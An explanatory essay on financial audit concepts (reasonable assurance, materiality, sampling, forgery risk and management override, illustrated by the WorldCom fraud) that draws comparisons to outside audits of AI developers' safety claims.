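# Reasonable assurance and management override in financial auditing, and what they imply for AI audits

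## What an audit is and who supplies the evidence

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Most countries legally require an audit every year for any company that sells shares to the public. Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A material misstatement is a false or missing item important enough to change what a reader of the accounts would decide. Auditors do not certify that nobody at the company has committed fraud, and they do much of their work using records the company itself produced.

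People who want outside checks on the companies that build advanced AI often start from financial auditing. *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes it as an obvious point of comparison and collects proposals to copy parts of it, such as a board that oversees the auditors. An auditor of an AI company would have a client that trains the model, keeps the test records and decides what the auditor sees. Financial auditors have long dealt with a version of this problem.

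### The three parties, and the board between them

Management, meaning the executives who run the company, prepares the accounts, and the auditor examines them. Investors and lenders rely on the accounts but usually cannot inspect the books themselves. Economists call this imbalance information asymmetry, and a rule filing at the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the audit as a way to reduce it.

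Management does more than prepare the accounts. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) publishes the auditing standards that most countries outside the US follow in some form. Under IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, an auditor works on the premise that management has accepted responsibility for the accounts and for whatever internal procedures keep them accurate. Management must also have agreed to hand over all the relevant information it knows of, provide anything further the auditor requests, and give the auditor unrestricted access to staff. The auditor has to rely on this agreement because auditors have no police powers. If an executive quietly breaks it, the auditor may see no sign that anything is missing.

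Shareholders elect a board of directors to supervise management. A few of the directors form the audit committee, which supervises the accounts and the audit. For companies listed in the US, the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) made this committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, who reports to the committee and not to the finance director. Committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The SEC reasoned that executives face pressure to meet the market's short-term expectations, and that auditors need somewhere to raise concerns away from management. The same rule requires the company to fund the committee, so the company being audited still pays the auditor, even where its executives no longer choose the firm.

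### What the opinion states

An auditor who is satisfied with a company's accounts issues an unqualified opinion (called "unmodified" in international standards such as IFAC's *ISA 700 (Revised)*). The US wording comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the audit rules for listed companies and inspects the firms that audit them. In the model report in the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditor tells the shareholders and the board that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows under a named set of accounting rules.

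The rest of the report limits what that sentence claims. The auditor states that management is responsible for the accounts, that the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them, and that the work included examining evidence "on a test basis", meaning that the auditor checked a selection of items. IFAC adds that the opinion offers no assurance about the company's future survival or how efficiently its managers run it. An auditor who could not carry out every procedure that seemed necessary may not give an unqualified opinion, and under the PCAOB's *AS 3105* this applies whether the client or circumstances prevented the work.

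An audit always starts from a claim made by someone other than the auditor. For example, a company asserts that it has a certain amount of cash, and the auditor gives an opinion on that assertion.

### Error, fraud and internal control

A misstatement is a gap between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require them to report. It is fraud if someone intended it and an error if no one did. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international auditing standards. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. Auditors are concerned with two kinds of fraud: false reporting, where managers make the accounts look better than they should, and theft of the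 company's assets. They do not rule on whether anyone has broken the law.

Intent matters to an auditor because someone who misstates a figure deliberately may also falsify the evidence that would expose it. A clerk who types an extra zero and a finance director who invents a deposit can put the same wrong figure in the ledger. Comparing the ledger with the bank statement will reveal the clerk's mistake, but not the director's invented deposit if the director has also replaced the statement. The IAASB therefore warns auditors that procedures that work well for detecting error may not detect fraud.

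Companies have their own procedures for preventing misstatements or catching them afterwards, which auditors call internal controls. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2019), from a US group that works with the auditing profession, gives the example of a supply room. One employee holds the key and another keeps the inventory records, so neither can take goods and hide the loss alone. Another control requires staff to match a delivery receipt with the supplier's invoice before they pay it. Splitting a task between two people works because they are less likely to make the same mistake or conspire than one person is to make a mistake or act dishonestly. The control fails if the two do conspire, or if a senior manager orders them to ignore it. Auditors call the second case management override.

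### What counts as evidence

Audit evidence is all the information an auditor uses to reach the opinion, including whatever contradicts management. An auditor can inspect documents, watch staff at work, ask questions, write to outsiders, redo the arithmetic, repeat a procedure independently, or check whether the figures are plausible given other data. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside it, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else, and when it is an original rather than a copy. Answers from the company's staff are never enough by themselves, and an auditor cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same.

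Under the standard, the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. They must investigate when something suggests that a document is false, but a good forgery may show no sign of being one.

Evidence also has to fit the particular assertion, because a document that settles one may be useless for another. For example, it is one assertion that a bank account exists, another that the company has listed all of its accounts and debts (which auditors call completeness), and a third that the money belongs to the company, free of other people's claims.

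### From the ledger to the auditor's file

Suppose a company reports that on December 31 it had €100 million in a bank account. The figure starts as an entry in the company's ledger, and this *record* is the first evidence the company supplies. In a well-run finance department, someone who has no power to make payments compares the ledger with the bank's statement every month. The auditor can test that control, but the company's own employees make both the entry and the comparison.

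The finance department also gives the auditor *documents*, such as a bank statement, perhaps as a PDF or a data file. The statement looks like outside evidence, but the client has handled it before the auditor sees it. The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a bank sends a company daily data on customers' payments and the company's software converts the data into another format before the auditor receives it. The auditor must then either compare a selection of payments with the bank statements or test the company's controls over the conversion. Those statements also reach the auditor through the company, so the auditor must have checked their reliability separately. The rule behind the example applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

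To get evidence that doesn't come from the client, the auditor asks the bank. Auditors call this confirmation, and for cash the PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires either a confirmation or direct access to information held by the bank. The auditor must choose which balances to confirm, send the request directly to the bank and receive the reply directly from it, without involving the company in any of these steps.

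The company still influences this evidence. The auditor chooses from a list of accounts, and much of what the auditor knows about the company's banking comes from the company. An auditor cannot write to a bank they do not know about. The Australian standard-setter's *Guidance Statement GS 016 Bank Confirmation Requests* (AUASB, 2022) notes that a confirmation can support the existence of a balance without supporting completeness. For example, a truthful letter about the €100 million would not reveal a €90 million loan from a lender the company had left off its books.

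The auditor then needs an address for the request. If the client provides it, a dishonest client can give one where an accomplice is waiting. British auditors can instead look up the address in a directory from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. *Bank reports for audit purposes*, from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, advises them to do so every time. The institute's stated reason is to avoid delay, since a misdirected request can take four or five working days to reach the right office, but using the directory would also keep auditors from sending requests to a false address.

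The bank also needs the client's permission, since it owes its customers confidentiality. The AUASB's *Appendix 3 Example Letter* is a form in which a company authorizes its bank to tell the auditor anything the auditor asks about its accounts. HSBC's UK arm, for example, takes audit requests only through the online platform Confirmation.com and requires either a digital signature that matches the customer's mandate or a copy of the customer's authority (UK Finance, 2024). A company can delay giving permission, but it cannot easily hide the delay, because the auditor knows that no answer has come.

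Finally, the auditor checks that the *reply* came from the address that received the request, identifies the sender, and includes the original request or some other sign that the bank is answering it. If a platform carries the messages, the auditor must find out whether the client can override its safeguards, and must not use the platform if the client can. The auditor can also leave the amount blank and ask the bank to fill it in, which gives better evidence than asking the bank to agree with a printed figure, though fewer recipients answer. The AUASB says that every reply carries some risk of interception, alteration or fraud, and suggests extra checks when the money is in an offshore bank. If the auditor cannot trust the reply, one alternative is to view the balance on the bank's secure website.

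If this process works properly, the document in the auditor's file comes from the bank that would owe the €100 million. The bank keeps its own ledger for its own purposes, so its figure would stay the same even if the company lied in every document it produced.

### From an internal test to a published claim

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models. The models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which determine how a model responds to what a user types. The developer sets the weights in a training run, which takes weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialized chips. Before release, the developer's staff run safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do dangerous things or tends to do them. They publish selected results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Sometimes an outside evaluator, an organization with relevant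 expertise, also runs tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further, with independent auditors who use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims.

A developer might want to state in its system card that its model cannot help with a serious cyberattack. Its engineers build a simulated corporate network, give the model hacking tools and a time limit, and count how often it breaks in. The *record* is a log on the developer's own computers, just as the ledger belonged to the company. The developer also designs the test and chooses the pass mark. Small choices can change the result, such as how many attempts the model gets or whether the engineers test a version trained to refuse such requests. If the model refuses, the test doesn't show what it could do for someone who found a way around the refusal.

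The *documents* are the write-up of those logs. An engineer may leave out a run that looked like a malfunction, whether in good faith or not. The *list* is the set of models and tests that the developer discloses. An undisclosed, more capable version kept for internal use is like a bank account that a company doesn't mention to its auditor.

The financial auditor's letter went to a bank, but an outside evaluator who wants to check the claim usually sends questions to the model through a connection provided by its client, the developer, and the answers come back from computers the developer controls. Unless the evaluator has some technical means of checking, it has to take the developer's word that the model being tested is the one customers will use.

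Developers give *permission* through a contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate the terms of non-public access case by case, that outsiders rarely see those terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. This influence also affects the *reply*. A bank's answer goes directly into the auditor's file, while an evaluator's findings may reach the public only as a paragraph in the developer's system card. Brundage and colleagues find that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or enough to tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

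An auditor cannot rerun last year's sales, but an evaluator with access to the model can design new tests and watch the results directly. By the PCAOB's ranking, that is stronger evidence than the developer's log. Even so, a claim that a model "cannot" do something is much harder to support than a claim that an account holds €100 million. A bank can look up the balance on a given date, whereas a hundred failed break-ins show only that the model failed a hundred times under those conditions. A better-prepared attacker might succeed on the next attempt. The developer may also change the model or the software around it after the test, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

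A financial auditor can check a company's cash balance against its bank's records, but no outside party keeps a comparable record of what an AI model can do. Investors and lenders act on the auditor's opinion because they cannot inspect the company themselves, and customers and governments may act on a model's system card for the same reason. Both kinds of audit therefore raise the question of what an auditor can certify when the client controls much of the evidence.

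## How auditors define and reach reasonable assurance

IFAC's *ISA 200* defines reasonable assurance as high but not absolute assurance, which an auditor reaches by collecting enough good evidence to reduce audit risk to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. The US definition is almost the same. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which sets out the general duties of listed companies' auditors, an auditor obtains reasonable assurance by using due professional care to reduce audit risk to "an appropriately low level". Due professional care means working with reasonable diligence and integrity, following the rules, and questioning the evidence.

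Both definitions cover fraud as well as error, so an auditor who approves accounts containing a large fraud cannot use the excuse that they were only looking for errors. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must qualify the opinion, decline to give one, or resign if the law allows it.

Neither IFAC nor the PCAOB attaches a number to "high" or "low". Each auditor has to decide how large a misstatement must be to matter and how much risk of missing one to accept, then work out how much checking will keep the risk within that limit.

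### Limited assurance

Companies also hire accountants to check information other than their accounts, such as figures on carbon emissions. The international standard for this work is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), under which an accountant can offer either reasonable or limited assurance. For limited assurance, the accountant accepts a higher risk of being wrong and does less work. Ciferi's *ISAE 3000 assurance engagements guide*, written for practitioners, describes that work as mainly asking questions and checking whether the figures look plausible, though the effort must still be "more than merely nominal".

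The wording of the conclusion also differs. With reasonable assurance, the accountant states directly that the company prepared the information properly in all material respects. With limited assurance, the accountant writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise. That statement's value depends on how thoroughly the accountant looked, since an accountant who had examined nothing could truthfully write it.

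Limited assurance is cheaper than reasonable assurance, and regulators sometimes accept it instead. The EU, for example, introduced a requirement for limited assurance on companies' sustainability reports, according to the accounting firm MHA. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, the lowest of which is limited.

### Materiality

Several small misstatements can be material together even if none of them alone would change a reader's decision. Under ISA 200, auditors have no duty to find misstatements that are too small to matter to the accounts as a whole.

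Auditors usually set a materiality threshold by starting with a percentage of a figure that readers watch closely. A common rule of thumb is 5% of profit before tax, which gives a threshold of €4 million for a company that earns €80 million. The auditor then adjusts for circumstances. A much smaller misstatement might matter because of its nature, for example if it turns a loss into a profit.

The auditor also needs a limit below €4 million for each part of the accounts, because misstatements of €3 million in sales and €3 million in inventory would together exceed that amount. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling, calls this limit "tolerable misstatement". It is the most that one account could be misstated without making the accounts as a whole materially wrong, even after adding misstatements in other accounts. In this example, the auditor might set it at €2 million for the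 money that customers owe the company.

These limits concern the size of a misstatement, but its cause matters too. Under AS 2315, an auditor who discovers fraud ordinarily has to consider its implications more broadly than those of an error. A forged invoice for €50,000 is far below any of the limits, but it gives the auditor a reason to doubt other documents from the same person.

### The audit risk model

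Auditors often think about how much work to do in terms of a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is the chance that an item would be materially wrong if the company had no controls. It is higher for complex calculations and for estimates. For example, a company may overvalue its inventory if new technology has made one of its products obsolete. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's own procedures miss it.

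The auditor can assess inherent and control risk but cannot change them, because they depend on the company. Under the PCAOB rules published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standards* (2010), an auditor who wants to rely on a company's controls must test them before rating control risk below the maximum. The auditor can reduce detection risk by doing more or better work.

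Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5%, and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk may then be at most:

0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125, or 12.5%

Out of 100 such items, 80 would start out materially wrong. The company's controls would prevent or correct 40 of those errors, leaving 40 for the auditor, who could miss no more than five. If the auditor had no confidence in the controls and set control risk at 100%, the maximum detection risk would fall to 6.25%, and the auditor would need more evidence.

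The 5% target is only an illustration. The PCAOB uses the same figure in an appendix to AS 2315, where it warns that the model leaves out some factors. IFAC describes risk assessment as a matter of judgment, "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement", and allows auditors to express the risks in words instead of percentages. Two competent auditors could put the same company's control risk at 30% and 60%, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. The model is useful for showing that a riskier item needs stronger evidence, but less useful for calculating how often audits fail.

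IFAC's definition of audit risk excludes the chance that an auditor rejects sound accounts, which it considers ordinarily insignificant. The PCAOB's discussion of sampling explains that an auditor who wrongly suspects a misstatement will do further tests, which will normally clear the matter up. The client also has a strong incentive to help correct this kind of mistake, whereas people who know about a fraud the auditor missed have a strong incentive to keep quiet.

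Multiplying the three risks also assumes they are independent, which is doubtful when senior managers commit fraud. In the PCAOB's illustration, an auditor with a 5% target puts inherent risk at 100% and control risk at 10%. Even without other tests, the auditor can then accept a 50% chance that the sample misses a material misstatement. But if a senior manager has ordered staff to ignore the controls, the true control risk is 100%, and the audit risk is 50% instead of 5%. For this reason, auditors must test for management override even at companies whose controls seem to work well.

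### How many items to check

Auditors rarely examine every transaction. The PCAOB justifies sampling on the grounds that checking everything would usually take more time and money than removing the remaining uncertainty is worth.

Suppose the company with the €2 million limit reports that customers owe it €100 million on thousands of invoices. The auditor relies on neither the company's controls nor any other test, so the sample alone must keep the risk of missing a €2 million misstatement to about 5%. One common method is monetary unit sampling, in which the auditor selects individual euros from the €100 million total and examines the invoice each belongs to. A €50,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as a €5,000 one. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) includes example paperwork for this method.

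The auditor multiplies the population by a "confidence factor", which is 3.0 for 95% confidence when the auditor expects to find no misstatements, and divides by the tolerable misstatement:

€100 million × 3.0 ÷ €2 million = 150 items

The factor of 3.0 comes from the chance that the whole sample misses the false invoices. If invoices worth €2 million are entirely false, each selected euro has a 2% chance of landing on one of them, so the chance that all 150 miss is 0.98^150, or about 5%. The factor is the number of false items that a sample of this size would include on average. In general, the chance of missing them all is approximately e^(−np), where *n* is the sample size and *p* is the false share of the population. This equals 5% when *np* is about 3.0.

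Auditors can also look up the answer in a table such as McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reprints figures from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. The table is for tests of controls, but the arithmetic is the same. An auditor who finds no failures among 150 items can conclude, with a 5% risk of being wrong, that the true failure rate is no more than 2.0%. If the auditor finds one failure, that upper limit rises to 3.2%.

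The PCAOB gives a smaller example, in which an auditor can tolerate failures in up to 5% of cases. Finding no failures in a sample of 60 may be good enough, but finding two or more may make the risk that the true failure rate exceeds 5% unacceptably high. The size of the population makes almost no difference to the sample size unless the population is very small. If customers owed €1 billion and the auditor could tolerate €20 million of misstatement, the sample would still be 150 items.

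Auditors cannot test completeness by sampling recorded entries, however large the sample. The PCAOB suggests that they look for unrecorded sales by starting with shipping documents and checking that each shipment led to a recorded sale.

### When the documents are forged

The 5% figure assumes that the auditor will recognize a false invoice on examining it. Suppose instead that a manager has invented the €2 million of sales and forged a delivery receipt for each one, and that the forgeries pass inspection nine times in ten. Each euro selected still has a 2% chance of belonging to a false invoice, but only a 0.2% chance of leading the auditor to detect one. The chance that the auditor detects no false invoices in a sample of 150 is 0.998^150, or about 74%.

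The sample would still include about three false invoices on average, but the auditor would probably accept all of them. The auditor would need to sample about 1,500 items to bring the risk back down to 5%. The table shows how quickly the required sample grows as the forgeries improve.

| Forgeries that pass inspection | Chance that 150 items expose nothing | Items needed for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
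| None | 5% | 150 |
| 50% | 22% | 300 |
| 90% | 74% | 1,500 |
| 99% | 97% | 15,000 |
| All | 100% | No number is enough |

If every forgery passes, the auditor could examine every invoice and still find nothing wrong.

The table probably overstates the benefit of larger samples, because it treats each inspection as an independent chance to spot a forgery. If one person made all the receipts from the same template, an auditor who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. In the extreme case, the auditor has a single one-in-ten chance of recognizing this forger's work, so the risk of missing the fraud stays at about 90% or more, however many receipts the auditor reads.

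Auditors can use sampling theory to calculate how likely a false item is to end up in the sample, but the theory assumes that they will recognize it. The PCAOB calls the risk of failures unrelated to sampling *nonsampling risk*. It warns in AS 2315 that if auditors fail to recognize misstatements in documents, the procedure is ineffective even if they examine every item. But for the risk formula in the same standard, the PCAOB assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible because of the audit firm's quality controls.

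That assumption is reasonable for most errors. A trained assistant who compares an invoice with the delivery receipt will usually notice an extra zero, and a supervisor can catch what a careless assistant misses. But supervision helps much less when someone has forged the receipt to satisfy a careful reader. The auditor then needs confirmation from the supposed customer, which works only if the customer is real and honest.

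Forgery also raises audit risk above the figure in the auditor's working papers. In the earlier example, the auditor could accept a detection risk of 12.5%, and the working papers would show an audit risk of 5%. If forgery raises detection risk to 74%, audit risk is actually about 30%. If the same manager has also bypassed the controls, making control risk 100%, audit risk is about 59%.

### The limits of an audit

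IFAC gives several reasons why an auditor cannot reduce audit risk to zero. One is that the accounts contain judgments, such as the company's estimate of how much its customers will fail to pay. If €3 million and €5 million are both defensible estimates, no amount of checking will show which one is right. The auditor can only assess whether the company's choice is reasonable and look for signs of bias, such as a series of estimates that all increase profit.

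Audit evidence is also usually "persuasive rather than conclusive". Even after testing for missing records, an auditor cannot be certain that the records are complete, and has no legal power to search the company's offices for more.

Time and cost also limit assurance. Accounts become less useful as they age, so investors want the opinion within a reasonable time, and they want it at a reasonable price. IFAC considers it impracticable for auditors to pursue every matter on the assumption that information is false until proven otherwise. Auditors therefore concentrate where they expect the greatest risk. However, IFAC does not accept difficulty or expense as a reason to skip a procedure that has no alternative.

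IFAC says these limits matter especially for fraud, and most when senior managers take part or several people conspire. Other records will often contradict an honest mistake, but people who commit fraud can alter those records too. Auditors normally take some comfort from documents that agree, but the agreement is much weaker evidence if the people committing the fraud arranged it. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the SEC warns auditors against concentrating on the risk of error and overlooking the risk of fraud.

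Some of these limits are partly a matter of choice. In 2000 a US panel on audit effectiveness recommended that auditors do some of their work like forensic investigators, presuming that managers might be lying, conspiring, overriding controls or forging documents. An investor group raised the idea again when the PCAOB was drafting AS 1000, but the PCAOB kept its neutral rule, under which auditors assume neither honesty nor dishonesty. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024) reports the PCAOB's reply that presuming dishonesty would have "broader implications" beyond the standard. Auditors could plan for forged documents more often than they do, but audits would take longer and cost more.

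Because of these limits, IFAC holds that finding a material misstatement after the audit does not by itself show that the auditor broke the rules. That depends on whether the auditor did the right work, gathered enough evidence and wrote a suitable report. IFAC adds that the limits of an audit do not justify settling for weak evidence. When a fraud is discovered, someone therefore has to examine the auditor's files to find out whether the auditor was careless or deceived by a skillful fraud.

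### The dispute over AS 1000

Audit firms and their US regulator, the PCAOB, recently argued about how fully the rules should explain the limits of an audit. In March 2023 the PCAOB proposed AS 1000 to replace four older standards that the AICPA had originally written. One of them, AS 1015, explained at some length why even a well-run audit might miss a fraud, and stated that an auditor "is not an insurer" and that the audit report is not a guarantee. The PCAOB's draft left out these passages and added an opening statement that auditors have a fundamental obligation to protect investors.

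The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents auditors of US listed companies, counted 28 comment letters on the proposal in its *Comment Letter Analysis* (2023). Sixteen came from accounting firms and related groups, and four from investors. Eight of the firms and groups objected that the draft went beyond existing standards and expanded auditors' responsibilities. Eleven warned that without the old explanation, readers might expect more from an audit than auditors undertake to deliver. Investors generally supported the draft.

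In its letter, the CAQ (2023) welcomed the plan to simplify the standards and keep the concept of reasonable assurance. But it asked the PCAOB to restore a description of what audits cannot do. The replacement text it proposed closely followed ISA 200 and included the statement that an auditor is not an insurer. The CAQ also worried that readers would mistake the words about protecting investors for a new legal duty. Another commenter feared that the PCAOB might now expect a level of assurance between reasonable and absolute.

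The PCAOB replied that it was clarifying auditors' duties and had not changed the meaning of reasonable assurance. It added the words "not absolute assurance" to the final text and agreed that absolute assurance is impossible, because auditors test selectively, estimates are uncertain and companies can falsify documents. But it declined to restore the longer explanation, and said that the difficulty of finding fraud did not reduce the auditor's duty to look for it. It also said the statement about investors reflected existing law and created no new legal obligation. The PCAOB turned down a request for guidance on how to tell when audit risk is low enough, because it considered this outside the standard's scope.

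The SEC approved AS 1000 in August 2024 for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15 of that year. In its *Order Granting Approval of Auditing Standard 1000* (2024), it praised the standard for focusing on what auditors must do rather than on the limits of their responsibility. By then most comments supported the standard, including the CAQ's.

The PCAOB has the better case on reasonable assurance. The definition in AS 1000 is very close to IFAC's, and both still depend on reducing audit risk to a low level, without specifying how low. The firms were partly right about the wider standard, since the SEC wrote that AS 1000 would "extend the requirement of due professional care" to areas such as public reporting and documentation. AS 1000 also omits the statement, found in the old AS 1015 and in ISA 200, that the later discovery of a misstatement is not in itself evidence of a bad audit.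 The firms could have quoted that statement in their own defense.

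## Management override of controls and the tests for it

Internal controls mainly restrain employees, because managers decide how the controls work and who operates them. A rule that two people must approve every payment does little to stop a finance director who can give orders to both of them or change the rule.

Suppose a company earned €70 million but reports a profit of €80 million. Its finance director could hide the difference by ordering a false journal entry (a record that moves an amount from one account to another). The director could also lower the company's estimate of how much its customers will fail to pay, or sell a building to a friend's company at an inflated price and privately promise to buy it back. If an employee's monthly check would reveal any of this, the director can tell the employee to sign it off anyway, and an auditor who later tests the check will find the signature.

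The US rules on management override are in the PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit*, now numbered AS 2401. The PCAOB warns that managers can order employees to help with a fraud or persuade them to. The managers may not think of it as fraud, for example if they expect to correct the figures once business improves. The IAASB notes that automated controls reduce honest mistakes, but that managers can still change the amounts the software posts, sometimes with little or no visible trace. The executives of an AI developer have similar power over its test records.

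### How WorldCom turned costs into assets

WorldCom, a large US telephone company, paid other companies to carry calls and data over their networks. These "line costs" made up about half of its expenses. WorldCom's board asked three new directors to investigate, and their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) describes how managers hid billions of dollars of line costs.

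Investors watched the ratio of line costs to revenue. WorldCom reported about 42% quarter after quarter, when the true figure was typically above 50%. In 1999 and 2000 its managers reduced reported line costs by about $3.3 billion by releasing accruals, the amounts a company sets aside for bills it expects to receive. By the end of 2000 they had almost run out of accruals large enough to use.

On April 17, 2001, operating managers warned that they could not cut costs enough to reach the target. Nine days later, WorldCom announced a ratio of 42%. It had *capitalized* part of its line costs, recording them as assets instead of expenses. A company may do this when it buys a cable, spreading the cost over the years the cable will be useful. But line costs were ongoing operating expenses, and the accounting rules and WorldCom's own policy required it to deduct them from profit immediately.

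Beresford and colleagues concluded that Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, apparently made the decision. He had at least the cooperation of David Myers, the controller, and Buford Yates, the director of general accounting. Nine months earlier, Myers and Yates had rejected a colleague's suggestion to capitalize unused network capacity because they found no support for it in the accounting rules. The investigators could not interview any of the three, but they traced the amounts for each quarter.

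| Quarter | Line costs recorded as assets | Reported pre-tax result | Result without the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2001 | $544 million | Profit | Smaller profit |
| Q2 2001 | $560 million | $159 million profit | $401 million loss |
| Q3 2001 | $743 million | Profit | Smaller profit |
| Q4 2001 | $841 million | $401 million profit | $440 million loss |
| Q1 2002 | $818 million | $240 million profit | $578 million loss |

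The total was about $3.5 billion. The last column removes only these entries and leaves WorldCom's other false entries in place.

For the first transfer, a director in general accounting gave a manager in his department a one-page list of amounts and account numbers. She made an entry that cut line costs by $771 million. Over the next few days she moved the amount between asset accounts until $544 million was in "Construction in Progress", an account for unfinished building projects. Releasing another accrual covered the remaining $227 million. She had no concerns at the time, because she often made entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support.

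WorldCom's control over capital spending ordinarily required a formal authorization, but the line-cost entries had none. Employees who kept the company's list of assets had to add the new "assets" by hand to make the list match the ledger. Several became worried, and by the fourth quarter some were refusing to take part. Two of the directors who had handled earlier transfers refused to arrange the last one, and another accountant made the entries two weeks later.

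The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, came close to finding the first two transfers. In August 2001 Myers and others at WorldCom saw a copy of Andersen's planned procedures, which included a review of projects in Construction in Progress. Six days later the director of property accounting moved $544 million out of that account and recorded it as ten fiber-optic cable assets of $54.4 million each. The next month a colleague moved the second quarter's $560 million out of it too. Beresford and colleagues thought the timing clearly suggested an attempt to keep Andersen from noticing. WorldCom's budget staff were also told to cut the 2001 line-cost budget retroactively by $2.7 billion, so that anyone comparing it with the reported costs would see nothing odd.

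### How the internal auditors found the entries

WorldCom also had internal auditors, employees who check the company's own operations. Their head, Cynthia Cooper, reported partly to Sullivan. In late 2001 her team received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion of capital spending, about a third of the total, to "Corporate". One of the auditors asked what the money was for. Soon afterwards someone revised the chart, and in its final report the team gave a figure of $174 million, noting in a footnote that this excluded line costs. The team was mainly looking at spending in the field and left the financial statements to Andersen.

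The internal auditors returned to the subject in May 2002. A finance director told them that "prepaid capacity" explained some of the differences between the company's reports on capital spending, but claimed not to understand the term. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until the third quarter, but she carried on. Her colleague Gene Morse got access to the system that held the journal entries and quickly found one of the transfers. He said the transfers were easy to spot because the amounts were so large and round.

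Cooper and another colleague, Glyn Smith, then went to the accountant who had made the entries. She sent them to Yates, who sent them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any. By then Cooper and Smith had contacted the chairman of the board's audit committee, on about June 12, according to a WorldCom statement that the SEC published. WorldCom announced the false accounting on June 25 and filed for bankruptcy within a month. Andersen, which KPMG had recently replaced as auditor, withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts.

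The entries were quick to find once someone could see them. That spring a manager in WorldCom's operations division, who had been given full access to the accounting system for a different project, also found them within minutes. Beresford and colleagues say the fraud lasted so long because Andersen's audits were inadequate, employees were afraid to speak up and controls were very poor. WorldCom is therefore a better example of how easily managers can override weak controls than of how they might defeat strong ones. If WorldCom's accountants had insisted on supporting documents for every large entry, Sullivan would have needed forgeries or more accomplices.

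### Why auditors must always consider override

Auditors can sometimes conclude that a particular kind of fraud is not a serious risk. Under international standards, they start by presuming that a company might inflate its revenue, but they can set the presumption aside in simple cases, such as a landlord with one property and one tenant. They cannot set aside the risk of management override. The IAASB accepts that this risk is greater at some companies than others but considers it present in all of them, so auditors must test for it whatever they think of the managers.

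One reason is that override is unpredictable. Another is that auditors learn little about it from testing the controls, since managers often override controls that otherwise appear to work.

Auditors normally link a serious risk to one assertion, such as the existence of a bank balance. The IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) explains that the board treats override as a risk to the accounts as a whole because managers who override controls often affect several assertions at once. The auditor must still consider where misstatements are most likely. Managers whose bonuses depend on profit have a reason to leave out expenses, while managers close to breaching the terms of a loan may overvalue inventory or omit debts.

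An auditor must therefore do the three tests that follow, but has considerable discretion over how many items to examine.

### Testing journal entries

The auditor first learns how the company records entries, who can make them, and who must approve them. The auditor also asks the people involved whether they have seen anything unusual. Some of WorldCom's accountants were worried enough to look for other jobs, so asking the right person might have exposed the fraud. But two finance directors who knew about the transfers told the internal auditors much less than they knew.

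Next, the auditor confirms that the company has supplied a complete list of entries. One way is to add all the listed entries to each account's opening balance and compare the result with the closing balance. If an account opened at €40 million, the listed entries add €12 million and it closed at €55 million, the list is missing entries worth a net €3 million. The auditor also has to look for "top-side" adjustments, which managers make directly to the draft accounts without changing the ledger.

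A large company may record millions of entries a year, so auditors often use software to pick out suspicious ones. The PCAOB describes some common signs of a false entry:

- It affects an unusual or rarely used account.
- The person who made it does not normally make entries.
- It comes at or after the end of the period and has little explanation.
- The amount is a round number.

Fraudulent entries are often made at the end of a reporting period, so the IAASB requires auditors to test some entries from that time and decide whether to test earlier ones. For each entry tested, the auditor looks for documents that show its business purpose. An entry for the cost of a new cable should be supported by an approved purchase and a supplier's invoice, whereas an auditor checking WorldCom's first transfer would have found a one-page list of numbers.

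This test works best against large, unexplained entries that managers make in a hurry. But a careful manager can use the PCAOB's list of warning signs to avoid them. Instead of recording ten assets of $54.4 million each, WorldCom's staff could have recorded 10,000 purchases of $54,400 each, spread them over the year and forged an invoice for every one. Even their actual entries lacked some of the usual signs. They made the first quarter's transfer in several stages, and the third quarter's entry was for $742,725,000, which a search for round numbers might have missed.

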